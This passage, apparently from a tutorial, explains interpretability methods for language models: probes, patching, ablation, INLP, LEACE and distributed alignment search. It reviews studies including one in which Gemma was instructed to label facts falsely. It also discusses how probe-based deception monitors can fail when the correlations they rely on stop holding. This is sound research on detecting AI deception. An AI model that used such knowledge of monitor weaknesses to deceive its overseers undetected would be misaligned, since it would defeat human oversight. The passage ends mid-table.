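Much of this information came from the pretrained word embeddings that the encoders started with. When the same encoder started with random embeddings, accuracy on tense fell to 63.8% and 63.1%, still about the same whether or not tense had varied in training.

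Ravichander and colleagues also trained encoders to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, after inserting the letter "c" into a random half of the strings. Probes could detect the "c" well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. Smaller encoders did the task equally well, but the "c" was harder to detect in them, which suggests that spare capacity helps encoders retain irrelevant information.

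These experiments used small MLPs as probes and didn't include an untrained encoder for comparison. A recurrent network with random weights might preserve the "c" too. The results therefore show that training didn't remove variables the task didn't need, but they don't show that training added them.

### A network that counts objects

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared what a probe can read with what the model uses across the layers of a vision transformer. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and keeps one token for each, plus a "CLS" token from which it computes its answer. They trained a 12-layer model to count from one to ten black shapes on a grid, and it reached 100% accuracy.

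Researchers used activation patching to test whether a network uses a token's activation when it counts shapes. They copied the activation from the network's run on one image into its run on another. For example, one image has a square and a rectangle, and the other has only the square. If copying a token's activation from the first run into the second changes the answer from 1 to 2, that activation influences the count. They also trained linear probes to predict the count from the activations of single tokens.

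| | Early layers | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object token: probe accuracy | low | weak but rising | over 90% |
| Object token: does patching change the count? | yes, if it adds or removes an object | yes, even for an object in both images | no |
| CLS token: probe accuracy | low | over 90% | over 90% |
| CLS token: does patching change the count? | no | no | yes |

The object tokens in the final layers provide the clearest case of a readable variable that the network doesn't use. This is partly because of the architecture, since information in an object token can't reach the output after the last attention step, even if a probe can read it easily.

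The evidence is less clear for the CLS token in the middle layers. Huang and Chang suggest that later attention layers are still writing the count into it from the object tokens. If so, those layers may overwrite the patched value, and the failure of the patch doesn't prove that the network ignores the count in the CLS token.

The object tokens in the middle layers seem to show the opposite mismatch, since they affect the model's count but a probe predicts the count poorly from them. However, they may carry something cruder than an exact count. When Huang and Chang copied the rectangle's token from an image with three objects into one with only the rectangle, the answer rose from 1 to 2 but never reached 3. The token might encode something like "there are other objects", and a probe trained to detect that could perhaps do so well. The probes also had only about 750 training images for 768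 dimensions, so too little data may explain some of their poor accuracy.

### Used but not linearly readable

A model can use a variable that no linear probe can read. Suppose a coordinate $h$ is 0 when a statement is true and either −1 or 1, equally often, when it is false. Any linear probe on $h$ has an AUROC of 0.5. But two ReLU units in the next layer can compute $\max(0,h)+\max(0,-h) = |h|$, which separates the classes perfectly, and the model can base its answer on this value.

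*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small recurrent networks that developed non-linear codes, layered "onion" representations, when trained to repeat sequences of symbols. It adds that, as of August 2025, no pretrained large language model was known to encode a variable non-linearly and use it, although some features take up more than one dimension. So when a linear probe fails on a large model, a good first check is whether the researchers chose the wrong variable, as with the Othello probes for "black" and "white", or the wrong position.

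### Splitting a truth probe into features

Even when a probe's direction does affect the output, its largest weights may be a poor guide to why. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, showed this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each activation as a sum of learned directions, or features, of which only a few are active at once:

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i d_i, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w\cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w\cdot d_i).$$

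Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is how strongly it is active. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model, to label factual statements "True" or "False" incorrectly. At layer 20, a truth probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They then ranked the autoencoder's 16,384 features by their alignment with the probe, $|w\cdot d_i|$, and, separately, by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

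The researchers removed groups of features by subtracting $f_i d_i$ from the activation, then counted how many answers flipped. "Shared" features ranked highly on both lists, while "probe-only" features ranked highly only on the probe's. Removing 16 shared features flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing probe-only features flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller on held-out statements, where removing shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

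A further comparison, averaged over five random seeds, included the probe's whole direction:

| What they removed | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features chosen for their contribution to the probe's output | 17.6% |
| 16 shared features | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 features with the largest gradients | 5.4% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

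Despite the paper's title, this probe found a direction that affects the model's answers. Judging a feature's importance from the probe's weights alone would be a mistake, because its contribution to the probe's output also depends on how strongly it is active. A feature with an alignment of 0.8 and a strength of 0.1 contributes 0.08, while one with an alignment of 0.2 and a strength of 5 contributes 1. Choosing features by their contribution recovered almost the whole effect.

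The random control is weak because few features are active on any one statement, so most of the 16 random ones are inactive and subtracting them changes almost nothing. Random features that are active as often as the ones being tested would be a better control. The comparison between shared and aligned features is more convincing, because removing the aligned ones took away more of the activation (13.9% of its length, compared with 5.7% for the shared ones) but flipped fewer answers.

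The flips also don't show that the model uses information about truth to lie, because removing the features mostly pushed it towards saying "False". In a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

The way researchers fit a probe matters too, and *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that regularised probes find directions that work better in interventions.

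### Similar readability, different effects

Two models can have similar probe scores but respond differently to the same kind of intervention. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) read relations between broader and narrower concepts from four models, but the directions it found only weakly controlled Qwen3 14B's word predictions.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, studied models that handle both text and images. For each model, they subtracted the mean activation for images from the mean for text to get a "vision–language axis". They then removed this axis while the model worked on text alone. One task was navigation, in which the model must decide whether a list of steps leads back to the start. The control task was evaluating logical expressions.

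In Chameleon-7B, removing the axis at layer 5 lowered accuracy on navigation by 27.6 points and raised it on the control task by 5.6. They tried the same thing in BAGEL, which processes images along one path to understand them and another to generate them. Using the axis from the understanding path, they found no selective effect:

| | Chameleon-7B | BAGEL, understanding path |
|---|---|---|
| Probe: does the route end ahead of the start or behind it? (majority class 67%) | 84% | 83% |
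| Probe: does it end further away than the median? (chance 50%) | 66% | 78% |
| Extra loss on navigation from removing the axis | 33 points | −7 points, not significant |

The probes, however, could use the whole activation, while the intervention removed only the vision–language axis, which Zhang and colleagues found was mostly a weak readout of the route. The result for BAGEL therefore shows that this axis doesn't selectively control navigation, but BAGEL may still use information about the route.

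In their most striking example, a probe on Emu3 classified whether the route ended ahead of the start or behind it with 90% accuracy, but the model answered only 12–18% of the same navigation questions correctly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model has the information but fails to use it. However, guessing on these yes-or-no questions would score about 50%, so the model's low score suggests that it often failed to give a valid answer. The probe also did best at the earliest layer, before the model had done much processing, so it may have relied on words such as "forward" and "backward". A text classifier trained on the same questions would show how much of the probe's accuracy those words explain.

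In Qwen3-VL-8B, the axis distinguished navigation questions from logical expressions with 54% accuracy, while random directions averaged 82.5%. Yet removing the axis had a far larger effect than removing any of 100 random directions. That effect was on a task about coloured objects, and accuracy on navigation hardly changed, which weakens the evidence for a mismatch between what a probe can read and what the model uses.

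### A ladder of claims

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims like these with a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their running example is refusal, when a model declines a harmful request:

| Rung | Question | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go together with refusal? | Refusal can be decoded from this layer. |
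| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing this layer affects refusal under the conditions tested. |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, which the model answered, would a different activation have made it refuse? | The change would have caused a refusal in this one run. |

Evidence from one rung can't establish a claim on a higher one. Probe results belong on the lowest rung, however accurate the probe is. If a probe predicts sentiment from layer 12 with 92% accuracy, sentiment is decodable there, but the model may not use it. The patching and ablation experiments above are on the middle rung. They show that an edit changes the output, but not that the edited part is the only mechanism or that the model would fail without it. Claims on the top rung also require assumptions about what else stays fixed in a particular run, which patching alone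 doesn't provide.

Joshi and colleagues also had language models compare the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of cases, the wording was stronger than the method supported. Of the 36 claims based on purely observational methods such as probes, 23 used wording from the top rung. This depends heavily on how they classified verbs. They treated "encodes" and "represents" as counterfactual claims but, as they acknowledge, many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that the information is there. With a more lenient classification, the share falls to 47%.

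### When readability is enough

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the model uses the variable. Someone who monitors a model for deception needs a probe that detects it accurately, whether or not later layers use the probe's direction. Joshi and colleagues note that this kind of classification also requires less precise knowledge of the representation than steering or editing the model does.

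Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, argues for treating probes as sensors, using six Pythia models, each at eight points in training. On four families of simple tasks, probes had AUROCs of at least 0.99 from step 1,000 onwards. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, adding the probe's direction to the activation affected the answer no more than adding a random direction did. In four of the other five, it pushed the answer the wrong way. About two of the 48 would cross Xun's threshold by chance, so the five exceptions are weak evidence of any effect.

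The intervention was deliberately simple, adding a single vector at one layer, and a stronger method might have worked. The early probe scores also need to be compared with an input floor. At step 1,000, the three largest models' answers were barely better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.57, so the probes may have been detecting information already plain in the prompt.

A monitor can rely on a cue that only correlates with a behaviour for as long as the correlation holds. Correlation is therefore the dangerous case for detection among the ways a readable variable can go unused, and a monitoring probe needs testing on data where the likely correlates don't track the behaviour. A variable that the model doesn't need is also less dependable, since further training could remove it without making the model's answers worse.

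Ravichander and colleagues point out that a failed probe can be more informative than a successful one. If linear and MLP probes both fail at a site despite plenty of data, later layers probably can't easily get the variable from there either, which narrows the search for where the model computes it.

Probes also take much less compute than interventions, so Zhang and colleagues suggest using them to choose which layers to intervene on first. This works only if the scores differ between layers and are highest where interventions have an effect. In Chameleon-7B, probes on the whole activation distinguished navigation questions from logical expressions perfectly at all 32 layers, so their scores gave no basis for choosing a layer. In the counting network, choosing by probe score would have meant patching the object tokens in the final layers, where patching did nothing, instead of the middle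 layers, where it changed the count.

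## Does deleting or swapping a representation settle whether it is used?

To find out whether a model uses a variable, researchers usually either delete it from the activations and check whether the model gets worse at its task, or swap in its value from another input and check whether the output changes to match. Both tests can mislead, though they seem more conclusive than a probe score. A deletion can leave the variable readable elsewhere in the activation, and a swap can succeed in a part of the network that plays no role in the task.

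### Ablating one direction

The simplest deletion is single-direction ablation. We scale the probe's weight vector to length 1, call the result $\hat w$, and remove each activation's component along it while the model runs:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w.$$

If the model's accuracy drops, people conclude that it relied on the variable. If accuracy stays the same, they conclude that it didn't.

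In the earlier example with four statements about Paris, the probe's weights were $(1,1)$. Ablating that direction moves "Paris is in France" from $(3,1)$ to $(1,-1)$ and "Paris is in Australia" from $(2,0)$ to the same point. Both negated statements move to $(-1,1)$, so no probe can separate the true statements from the false ones any more.

*Refit the Probe* gives an example where ablation doesn't show whether a model needs a variable. Suppose an activation contains two copies of a yes-or-no variable, $h = (y,y)$, and the probe reads only the first. Ablating that copy changes the activation to $(0,y)$. The old probe no longer works, but a new probe trained on the ablated activations can read the second copy perfectly. If the later layers read the first copy, the model fails at its task, and if they read the second, its performance doesn't change. Neither result settles whether the model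 needs $y$, because $y$ was available throughout.

The remedy is to refit the probe after the ablation and check that it fails. *Refit the Probe* did this on small networks with four layers of 128 dimensions, using three tasks:

- **Parity:** say whether the number of 1s so far is odd.
- **S3:** track the order of three objects as they are rearranged.
- **Brackets:** report how many brackets are currently open.

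In 58 of the 60 networks, which covered five architectures, the refitted probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original. Refitted probes also recovered after the study deleted all $K-1$ directions spanned by the weights of a probe for $K$ classes.

Ablating a direction can also have almost no effect because activations barely vary along it. In a pretrained Mamba model (an alternative to the transformer that updates a running state), activations varied no more along the probe direction for parity than along a random direction, and ablating the probe direction lowered accuracy by 0.02%. The effect of ablation also depends on the layer. In the four-layer Mamba networks, bracket probes were perfect at several layers, so the choice of "best" layer was arbitrary. Ablation lowered accuracy by 12–14% at one of these layers and had no effect at the next.

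### Erasing everything a linear probe can read

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) extends ablation until the refitted probe fails:

1. Train a linear probe for the variable.
2. Project the probe's directions out of all the activations.
3. Train a new probe on what is left.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common class.

Repeated deletion can take many rounds, and each one removes more of the activation. *LEACE* (2023) shows that deleting far fewer directions is enough. It proves that no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activation. For a yes-or-no variable, deleting one direction, the difference between the two class means, is therefore enough.

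Equal class means are sufficient to prevent a linear probe from beating a constant prediction. The usual losses are convex, so by Jensen's inequality the probe's expected loss is at least what it would be if we replaced each activation with its class mean. If the means are all equal, the probe would then give the same output for every input.

In the example with two copies, the difference of means is $(1,1)$, and deleting that one direction is enough to remove both copies. The ablation failed because it deleted the probe's weight vector instead. Here too, a probe's weight vector and a concept direction aren't interchangeable.

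Many deletions satisfy the equal-means condition. Least-squares concept erasure, also called LEACE, is the one that changes the activations least in mean squared distance:

$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P\, W\,(h-\mu).$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean activation and $W$ is a whitening matrix, which rescales the activations to have equal variance in every direction. $P$ projects onto the differences between class means in those whitened coordinates, and $W^+$ undoes the whitening.

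Ablation moved the activations for the Paris statements, $(3,1)$ and $(2,0)$, to $(1,-1)$, where the coordinates sum to 0. In the original activations the sum was always 2 or 4, so the later layers have never received such an input and might fail for reasons unrelated to truth. LEACE moves both activations to $(2.5,0.5)$, which sets the sum to its average value, 3. According to *MidSteer* (2026), deleting a steering direction is the same as LEACE when the activations are already centred and whitened.

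The guarantee covers only linear probes and the losses used to train them. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still be informative under AUROC when the class means are equal. Suppose true statements are at 0 on some coordinate, while two thirds of false ones are at −1 and the rest are at 2. Both means are 0, so a logistic probe learns nothing, but ranking statements by this coordinate gives an AUROC of 0.67.

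A network can also use a variable after LEACE has erased it. In the earlier example, false statements were at −1 or 1, true ones were at 0, and the two classes had the same mean. LEACE would leave those activations unchanged because the means were already equal, so the next layer could still tell true from false.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test which grammatical properties BERT needs for predicting words. They erased each property from the last layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. BERT was 94% accurate before any deletion, and the other accuracies, in per cent, were:

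| Property | Probe | Most common class | Directions deleted | Words, property erased | Words, random directions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
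| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The result is clearest for phrase boundaries. Probes identified them about 25 points better than guessing, yet erasing them didn't hurt word prediction at all. In this experiment, BERT's input included the word it was predicting, which is why it did so well. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, erasing phrase boundaries lowered the prediction score by about 1 point.

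The random control matters a great deal for grammatical relations. Erasing them with INLP deleted 738 of 768 dimensions and badly hurt BERT's accuracy, but deleting 738 random dimensions hurt it nearly as much. When words were hidden, INLP found 820 directions, more than the activation has dimensions, and both the INLP and random deletions left BERT with 4.7% accuracy. The theorem in *LEACE* implies that 40 directions would have been enough to erase the 41 relations.

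Elazar and colleagues checked whether INLP had removed more than the property by giving the correct labels back to the model and retraining its output layer. Accuracy returned to at least 92.7% for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 73.8%. INLP had evidently deleted other useful information when it removed grammatical relations.

Elazar and colleagues concluded that probe accuracy doesn't correlate with a property's importance to the model. Over the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the drop in word accuracy is −0.09. But this uses raw probe scores, which partly reflect how common the most common class is. Named entities have the highest score, but always guessing the most common class would be 86.1% accurate. If we subtract each property's baseline from its probe score, the correlation rises to 0.77. If we also subtract the damage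 from random directions, it is about 0.5. With only six properties, none of these correlations is significant, so we can't conclude from this study whether probe scores generally track importance. The result for phrase boundaries does show that a readable property can be unimportant at a given layer.

### Erasure compared with single-direction ablation

*Refit the Probe* applied INLP to its small networks, deleting up to 100 of the 128 dimensions. It measured the relative drop in accuracy, (accuracy before − accuracy after)/(accuracy before − chance), so a drop of 1 means that the network fell to chance. On Parity and S3, ablating a single direction had produced drops of 0 to 4.9%. Erasing the subspace found by INLP produced drops of 0.78 to 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while erasing random subspaces of the same size produced drops of at most 0.039. An appendix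 reports single-direction drops of 19% and 32% for two of the Parity networks, which conflicts with the 4.9% figure, but even these are far smaller than the drops from erasing the INLP subspace.

Some of the results, averaged over four training runs, were:

| Task and network | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy left (chance) | Drop | Drop, random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.52 (0.50) | 0.97 | 0.00 |
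| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 0.51 (0.50) | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 0.86 (0.50) | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| S3, Mamba-2 | 77 | 0.18 (0.17) | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Brackets, transformer | 100 | 0.31 (0.09) | 0.93 | 0.59 |

The LSTM, an older recurrent network, is a problem for the study's interpretation. After INLP had removed 100 directions, its limit, a probe could still read parity with 86% accuracy, but the network's own accuracy had fallen almost to chance. By the study's own argument about refitted probes, this drop doesn't show that the network needs parity. The probe fell to chance in every run before the limit in only three of the fifteen combinations, the two Mamba-2 rows and the Mamba row on Parity. The evidence without this problem is therefore two near-total drops and one mixed result.

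The mixed result varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.40. In one run, INLP had to remove only 23 directions to lower the probe's accuracy to 51.4%, and the network still did the task as well as before. The network may have used a non-linear representation of parity, which linear erasure can't remove.

On the bracket task, deleting even 100 random dimensions was very damaging, so a fairer comparison deletes 32 directions in every network. The drop for the transformer was then 0.83, compared with 0.04 for random directions. For the LSTM it was 0.57, compared with 0.28 for random directions, which is much weaker evidence.

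The study also fine-tuned two pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, on Parity. Erasing up to 256 of their 768 dimensions lowered performance by 0.71 in Pythia (standard deviation 0.35 over four runs) and 0.89 in Mamba (0.19), while erasing random subspaces lowered it by 0.02 and 0.01. Across Parity and brackets, only 4 of 16 fine-tuned models fell to chance within the 256-dimension limit, so most of these erasures were incomplete too.

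The layer where a probe reads a variable best isn't necessarily the layer where ablating the probe's direction does the most damage. On the bracket task, probe accuracy in Mamba-130M peaked at 99% at layer 23, but ablation lowered performance by only 0.7% there, compared with 46% at layer 19. In Pythia-160M, probe accuracy peaked at layer 11 and ablation damage at layer 7, though the probes were close to their maximum from layer 6 onwards, so the layer 11 peak is not very meaningful. This comparison used single-direction ablation, which measures how fragile a layer is, not whether the model needs the variable there.

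### Swapping a value from another input

An interchange intervention replaces part of one input's activation with the corresponding part from another. It makes a more specific prediction than a deletion, because we can say what the new output should be. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the patched activation is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{base}} + (v\cdot h_{\text{source}} - v\cdot h_{\text{base}})\,v.$$

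Suppose we think a network adds three numbers by first computing $s = a+b$ and then $s+c$. Its hidden activation is $h = (s+c,\; s-c)$, and its output is the first coordinate. We choose a base input and a source input:

| | $a, b, c$ | $s$ | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | (6, 0) | 6 |
| Source | 4, 5, 6 | 9 | (15, 3) | 15 |

If we put the source's value of $s$ into the base run, the output should be $9+3 = 12$. Copying the first coordinate gives 15 and copying the second gives 6, so neither coordinate holds $s$ by itself. We can instead copy the projection onto $v = (1,1)/\sqrt2$, which is $6/\sqrt2$ for the base and $18/\sqrt2$ for the source. This adds $(12/\sqrt2)\,v = (6,6)$ to the base activation, giving $(12,6)$ and an output of 12.

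Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base–source pairs for which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. In this example it is 100% for $v$.

Activations have thousands of dimensions, so we can't guess the right direction. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns it by gradient descent. DAS starts with an arbitrary direction or set of directions, patches activations along it between many pairs of inputs, and adjusts it to bring the network's outputs closer to the algorithm's predictions, keeping the network's weights fixed. Researchers then measure interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs. Unlike a probe, DAS isn't trained to predict the variable from the activation.

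Swaps and deletions can give very different impressions of the same layer. In the Mamba-130M model fine-tuned on Parity, *Refit the Probe* copied the whole activation at one position from a source run into another run at layer 22, the second-to-last layer. This moved the output 97.5% of the way to the source run's answer. But ablating the probe's direction did not do clearly more damage than ablating a random direction at any layer.

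### When a swap works for the wrong reason

DAS optimises for an effect on the output, so it can find a direction that has the right effect but that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network that copies its input $x$:

$$x \;\mapsto\; h = (x,\,0,\,x) \;\mapsto\; 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

The network uses only $h_3$. The first unit, $h_1$, varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second, $h_2$, could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always 0.

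Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Patching along $h_3$ gives $(1,0,5)$ and the correct output, 5. We can also patch along $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which has no $h_3$ component. The projections differ by $4/\sqrt2$, so we add $(2,2,0)$ and get $(3,2,1)$. The output is again $2\times2+1 = 5$. The patch has used the variation in $h_1$ to activate $h_2$, creating a pathway that the network never uses on real inputs. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

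They found a similar case in GPT-2. The task was to complete sentences that first mention two people, such as Mary and John, and then break off after saying that John gave something to. The right answer is the name that has appeared only once, here "Mary". Earlier work had found that certain attention heads write the position of the repeated name into the residual stream, where later heads read it. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them and seemed to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a name-position direction in this MLP's hidden units and another in the residual stream. They measured how far patching reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 0% means no change and more than 100% means that it prefers the wrong name on average:

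| Patch | Reduction in preference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All of the MLP's hidden units | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part the later heads can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream at that position | 123.6% | 54.8% |

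If the MLP normally carried the name's position, patching all its hidden units should have worked at least as well as patching one direction. Instead, patching them all slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right name. Most of the MLP direction's effect also depended on its disconnected part, the component that can't affect the MLP's output. The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its hidden space are disconnected in this way.

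The most convincing evidence is that Makelov and colleagues found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices. So a successful patch in the MLP can't show that the MLP learned anything about names. They recommend searching in the residual stream, since everything the model computes at a position has to pass through it, and checking the result with other methods.

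### A reply to the illusion argument

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the test for an illusion can reject a faithful direction. In the copying network, they split the $h_3$ direction, $(0,0,1)$, into a disconnected part, $(0,-0.4,0.8)$, and a connected part, $(0,0.4,0.2)$. Patching only the connected part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so $h_3$ appears to be an illusion too.

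This result depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length. If we scale it back to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 and $h_3$ passes, but so does the illusory direction, because its connected part points the same way. Without rescaling, the illusory direction gives 2.6 and looks better than the faithful one. The test can't identify the illusory direction in this network either way. Makelov and colleagues say the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the hidden layer swaps the roles of the two directions.

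Wu and colleagues also argue that flipping 4.2% of predictions is effectively a null result, given that GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that nearly halving the model's preference through a single component is a large effect, because several components usually contribute to one answer. In a separate experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that a direction learned this way only has to force one particular answer.

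The two groups mostly agree on what happens in GPT-2. Wu and colleagues also got about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, and both sets of results favour the residual stream as the place where GPT-2 represents the name's position. The groups disagree about whether "illusion" is the right word for directions that work partly through disconnected dimensions.

### Flexible maps can fit any network

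DAS normally looks for a linear subspace. If networks can encode variables non-linearly, it seems natural to let DAS learn a non-linear map as well. It would transform the activation, swap some of the transformed coordinates, and transform the result back. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that with no limit on this map, the method can match any algorithm to any network, given five assumptions:

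1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
2. Different inputs have different activations at every layer.
3. Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

Since each input has its own activation, a flexible enough map can identify the input, compute the algorithm's intermediate variable itself, and output an activation that produces the required result. The computation we wanted to attribute to the network then happens in the map, and an unrestricted probe has the same problem.

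The study tested this by having Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters complete sentences with the right name. Non-linear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task around step 3,000 of training, but an eight-layer non-linear map scored almost perfectly at every step. Linear maps stayed much closer to the model's own performance and were nearly perfect only at the end of training. However, they sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may also have learned some of the task.

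Such maps don't necessarily generalise. When the training and test sentences used different names, the accuracy of the non-linear map was low. A learned map can also fail because it isn't powerful enough. In a task about comparing vectors, maps for one proposed algorithm stayed at about 50% accuracy, although according to the theory a perfect map exists.

Restricting DAS to linear maps avoids this problem but assumes that the network represents the variable linearly. If we allow non-linear maps, we have to decide how complex they can be. Researchers haven't found a principled way to decide this for either these maps or probes.

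### Noise floors for interventions

An intervention therefore needs a noise floor just as a probe does, and the right one depends on the intervention:

| Intervention | Compare it with | What the comparison can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating a direction | Random directions with similar variance | Damage that any such deletion would cause |
| Erasing a subspace | Random subspaces of the same dimension | Damage from deleting that many dimensions |
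| Either deletion | A probe refitted afterwards | A variable that is still readable |
| Patching a direction | Patching the whole component, and patching without the disconnected part | A dormant pathway |
| DAS | The same search with random weights | A map that does the work itself |
| DAS | New names, objects and sentence patterns | Memorised examples |

A probe refitted after the deletion should score no better than the noise floors for ordinary probes. It also needs enough training data, or it may fail even though the variable is still there.

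Random subspaces are a fairly weak control. In the Parity networks, deleting up to 100 random dimensions out of 128 barely hurt performance, so these deletions must have left parity in a usable form. This shows that losing that many dimensions isn't harmful in itself, but the damage from erasure may not be specific to parity, because INLP may also have deleted other important variables that overlap with it. A stricter test would erase a different variable that is equally readable but irrelevant to the task, using the same number of directions.

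When a deletion passes these checks, a drop in accuracy means the later layers depend on something in the deleted subspace, which could be the variable or something correlated with it. If accuracy doesn't drop, the model doesn't need a linearly readable version of the variable at that layer and position, but it might still use a non-linear version or get the variable from other tokens through attention. *LEACE* makes that last possibility less likely with concept scrubbing, which erases the variable at every layer in turn.

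A swap that beats its own noise floors provides evidence a deletion can't, because it changes the output to a specific predicted answer. For example, if erasing $s$ makes a network fail, the erasure might have damaged its general ability to add. Such damage wouldn't explain why patching in $s = 9$ makes the network answer 12.

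## Do probes and interventions find the same directions?

Linear probes and distributed alignment search (DAS) can both find a direction for the same variable. A probe finds it by predicting the variable, and DAS finds it by optimising swaps of activations. If the two directions usually matched, a probe could replace the search with less compute. *Pretty Linear Liars* compared them in two transformers. Ordinary least-squares probes were almost perpendicular to the DAS directions, but penalising large weights brought the probes within 30° of them.

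### Why least squares favours quiet directions

To see what the penalty does, we can describe each activation by its coordinates along the principal components. These coordinates are uncorrelated across the dataset, so fitting the probe splits into a separate problem for each component. Let $z_j$ be example $j$'s coordinate along one component and $f_j$ its target value, both centred on zero. The probe chooses the weight $w$ that minimises

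$$\sum_j (wz_j - f_j)^2 + \lambda w^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero and dividing by the number of examples $n$ gives

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(z,f)}{\mathrm{var}(z)+\lambda/n}.$$

Least squares is the case $\lambda = 0$, and ridge regression is the case $\lambda > 0$.

Even if a component is unrelated to the target, their covariance in a sample of size $n$ will typically be about $\sigma_z\sigma_f/\sqrt n$ in magnitude, where $\sigma_z$ is the standard deviation of the activations along the component and $\sigma_f$ is that of the target. Least squares divides this covariance by $\sigma_z^2$, giving a weight of about $\sigma_f/(\sigma_z\sqrt n)$, which grows without limit as $\sigma_z$ approaches zero. Ridge regression adds $\lambda/n$ to the denominator, so the weight shrinks towards zero instead.

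For example, take 8,000 examples, a target with variance 1 and a penalty of $\lambda = 10{,}000$:

| Component | Standard deviation | Covariance with target | Least-squares weight | Ridge weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud, correlates with the target at 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Quiet, unrelated to the target | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1.12 | 0.0001 |

The quiet component hardly affects the least-squares predictions, because its weight multiplies a coordinate of about 0.01. But that weight accounts for 98% of the weight vector's squared length, so the vector points almost entirely along the quiet component. If we swap activations along this vector, the loud coordinate moves only about 2% of the way to its value in the source run. A network that uses the loud component would barely respond, even though the probe predicts the target from that component. Swapping along the ridge vector moves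 the loud coordinate almost all the way to its source value.

### Two networks, three methods

The first test used a four-layer transformer with 64 dimensions, which other researchers had trained to predict the output of a hidden Markov model. This model moves randomly between three hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. The best possible predictor tracks a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. *Pretty Linear Liars* trained probes for the belief state on every sequence of up to eight symbols. It then shifted the activations so that a probe would output a different belief state, and compared the transformer's next-symbol probabilities with the correct ones for that belief state.

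The second test used Llama-2-7B and 8,000 prompts about people born between 1900 and 1999. Each prompt gave a name followed by "was born in 19", so the next digit was the decade. The probes predicted the birth year from the layer 8 activation at the end of the name. The intervention replaced one person's activation along the chosen direction with another's. Its error was the squared difference between the model's average predicted decade after the replacement and the second person's actual decade.

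| Network and method | Prediction loss | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
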